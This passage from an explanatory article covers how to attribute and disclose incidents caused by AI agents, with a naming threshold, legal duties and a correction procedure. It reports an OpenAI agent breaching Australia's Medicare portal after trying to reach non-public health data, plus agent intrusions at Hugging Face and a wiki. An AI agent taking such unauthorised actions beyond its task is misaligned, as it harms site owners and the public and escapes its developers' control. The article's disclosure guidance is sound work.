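| From the access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Services Australia lost the chance to investigate while the traces were fresh |
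| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | The agency could not fix a flaw that OpenAI knew about |
| From the email to staff reading it | Almost 36 hours | The flaw stayed unexamined a little longer |
| From staff reading it to a report to the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | Four days | National specialists joined the investigation later |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office learning of it | Nine days | Officials had less time to prepare, and worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first |
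| From the email to the public announcement | 14 days | Other site owners had no warning to check their own logs |

The 29 days are the hardest to defend. Services Australia's testers confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed, so it had probably been open since June. OpenAI explained in its email that using the flaw required no private account or password. There is no public evidence that anyone else used it, but for at least four weeks only OpenAI could have warned the agency.

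According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, OpenAI said it discovered the access in August during a review of its agents' activity, which it had started partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI also said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

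The size of the review reasonably explains much of the first delay. It doesn't explain why OpenAI waited after its security team had recorded the incident, and OpenAI gives no reason in its quoted statements. Anthropic, whose review was far smaller, notified the three organisations on 27 July, at most six days after the OpenAI disclosure that prompted the review.

Australia's own government systems did not detect the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* (Asianet Newsable) reports that he criticised OpenAI for taking "way too long" and for using a public mailbox. Services Australia had set up the mailbox for security tips from the public, but its staff checked it once a day.

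The early public account was both too broad and too reassuring. Albanese mentioned three other websites that the agent might have affected. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles then called the activity there "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the activity on one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site, was not normal use, though it may have done no damage. Information Age's later article reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before turning to Medicare.

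OpenAI's account may have changed too. OpenAI said in a September email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but EconoTimes reported in October that, according to OpenAI, the model had obtained some. Either OpenAI learned more or EconoTimes made a mistake, and a dated correction from OpenAI would show which.

### A threshold for naming

An observer can make two mistakes: acting on a false claim, or failing to act on a true one. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C the cost of acting wrongly, and B the cost of failing to act when the claim is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × B. Acting is therefore better when:

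p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C. The observer should act when:

p > C / (B + C)

The harm from a wrong or missing attribution depends on what the observer plans to do. A false public accusation may hurt a company's reputation for years, since corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the original. A mistaken private notice may waste only a few hours of its recipient's time on a search. Missing a true claim does much more harm at the private stage, because a victim who hears nothing can't fix anything. Once the victim knows, waiting a week to name the developer usually does less harm.

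With invented costs, the results are:

| Action | C | B | Act above | Expected cost of acting at 50% | Expected cost of not acting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the company publicly | 9 | 1 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Send a private notice | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.5 | 2 |

An observer who is only 50% confident in an attribution should notify the people affected without naming the developer. Hugging Face did something close to this on 16 July 2026, when it disclosed the intrusion without naming anyone. Its readers could check their accounts straight away.

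The observer should apply the threshold to each claim separately. Suppose there is a 91% probability that a company is the developer and a 67% probability that it ran the agents. If the threshold lies between those figures, the observer may name the company as the developer but not as the party that ran the agents.

A result of 91% only just passes, and the earlier DseWiki calculation fell to 83% under another reasonable assumption. Instead of disputing a few percentage points, the observer can change the article to give the likelihood and the rival explanations beside the company's name. A mistake should then do less damage, which lowers C. If C halves from 9 to 4.5, the threshold falls to 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%.

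The calculation was easy for OpenAI in the Medicare portal case because by August it had its own records of the run, which put the probability that its agent was responsible far above 20%. It did not need to finish reviewing billions of other runs before writing to Services Australia.

Nobody can say whether a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missing name, which is the ratio a 90% threshold assumes. The harms fall on different people and have no common unit, as with a company's lost contract and a flaw left unfixed at a hospital. An observer who presents the threshold as a measurement misleads readers.

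The rule is still useful because only the ratio of C to B matters, and the decision often stays the same across a wide range of ratios. If wrongly naming a company is four to 19 times as bad as missing a true claim, the threshold for naming runs from 80% to 95%. If failing to notify a victim is two to nine times as bad as a mistaken notice, the threshold for notice runs from 33% down to 10%. Someone who is 50% sure should therefore notify the victim but not name the company throughout both ranges.

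Naming a company at 50% confidence makes sense only if staying silent would do at least as much harm as a false accusation. That might be true while an agent is still destroying data and only a public warning would reach its victims, but it seems unlikely for a wiki whose agents left in June.

B and C also depend on whose losses the observer counts. A volunteer who thinks only about being sued will set C too high, and a reporter who thinks only about losing a scoop will set B too high. Private notices also take up recipients' time. Someone who sends ten notices, each with a 20% chance of being right, should expect eight to be wrong, so each notice should be narrow enough for the recipient to check quickly.

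### What the law requires, and of whom

Defamation law applies to whoever publishes an attribution, including a newspaper or blogger who repeats it. In general, a company may have a claim if somebody communicates a false statement of fact about it to other people and this damages its reputation. The details differ widely:

- In England and Wales, a company must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. A publisher who relies on truth as a defence has to prove it. There is a separate defence for someone who reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest.
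- In the United States, on a matter of public concern, the company generally has to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher was at fault. If a court treats the company as a public figure, it must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- In Australia, most for-profit companies with ten or more employees can't sue for defamation, although they may have other claims.

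The word "allegedly" offers little protection, because repeating an accusation can carry the same liability as making it. Stating the true facts behind a conclusion generally makes it safer to publish. For example, a wiki's owner can prove that an account called TarnwickResearcher made 31 edits, but not that Tarnwick attacked the wiki.

An email sent only to the suspected company is not normally defamatory, because nobody else receives it. A notice that names the suspect to a victim reaches a third party, but many legal systems protect honest warnings to people with a legitimate interest in them. Anyone planning to name a company publicly should get advice on the law where their readers are.

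The EU AI Act places its reporting duties on companies, not outside observers. Under Article 73, the provider (roughly, the developer) of a high-risk AI system on the EU market must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most serious disruptions of infrastructure.

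A deployer of a high-risk system who identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act largely excludes research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, so it is less certain whether it applies to agents running on an unreleased internal model.

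"Reasonable likelihood" means the provider can't wait for certainty about the cause. Neither article requires a company to tell the victim or the public, and neither would have required OpenAI to notify Canberra. These articles don't require outside observers to report, but anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority.

### Publishing and correcting an attribution

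1. **Notify the affected party.** Describe what happened, with times in UTC, and say how sure you are. Use a security contact and ask for confirmation that a person has read the message. If nobody replies within a day, telephone or try the national cybersecurity agency. AISI told GitHub about its agent's activity before publishing, and GitHub suspended the agent's account and helped to notify users.
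2. **Ask the suspected company.** Send the exact claims you plan to make about it and enough evidence for it to search its records, while holding back a few details to test its answer. Contact every other organisation that the draft names, including hosts and software makers. Modal or the ExploitGym maintainers could have explained their roles before 27 July.
3. **Set a deadline.** A week is reasonable when the activity has stopped, because the company has to search its logs and not repair anything. Allow less time if people are still at risk. If the company doesn't answer, write that it did not reply by the date given, and don't treat its silence as an admission.
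4. **Release evidence that others can check.** Publish saved pages, hashes, times and addresses, but black out access keys and personal data. Leave out details of a flaw until its owner has fixed it.
5. **State the rival explanations.** Include a hoax, a customer using the company's model and any other explanation that fits, with the evidence for and against each. Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity might have been narrower if Cloudflare had discussed the possibility of a shared browser supplier at the start.
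6. **Date every correction.** Keep the old wording visible, give the new wording and explain what evidence changed it.

Dubach argues that changing a public account is a failure only if it is done silently. He labels each claim "confirmed", "assessed", "unknown" or "corrected" so readers can see which parts might still change. OpenAI (2026) added a section headed "Update on July 28, 2026" to its statement about Hugging Face, so readers can see what it added and when.

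In the Tarnwick case, the wiki's owner had announced that Tarnwick's agent vandalised the site. Once the dealer comes forward, the owner could publish this correction: "We made this correction on 20 March. On 6 March we wrote that Tarnwick's agent had vandalised this wiki. Tarnwick developed the model, but a car-parts dealer ran the agent and has told us that it did not ask for the edits. We have seen the dealer's account records."

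The owner should send the correction to everyone known to have repeated the claim, starting with the incident databases. Hugging Face's early wording was still on Tildes after Hugging Face had replaced it, and a reader there has no reason to look for a newer version.
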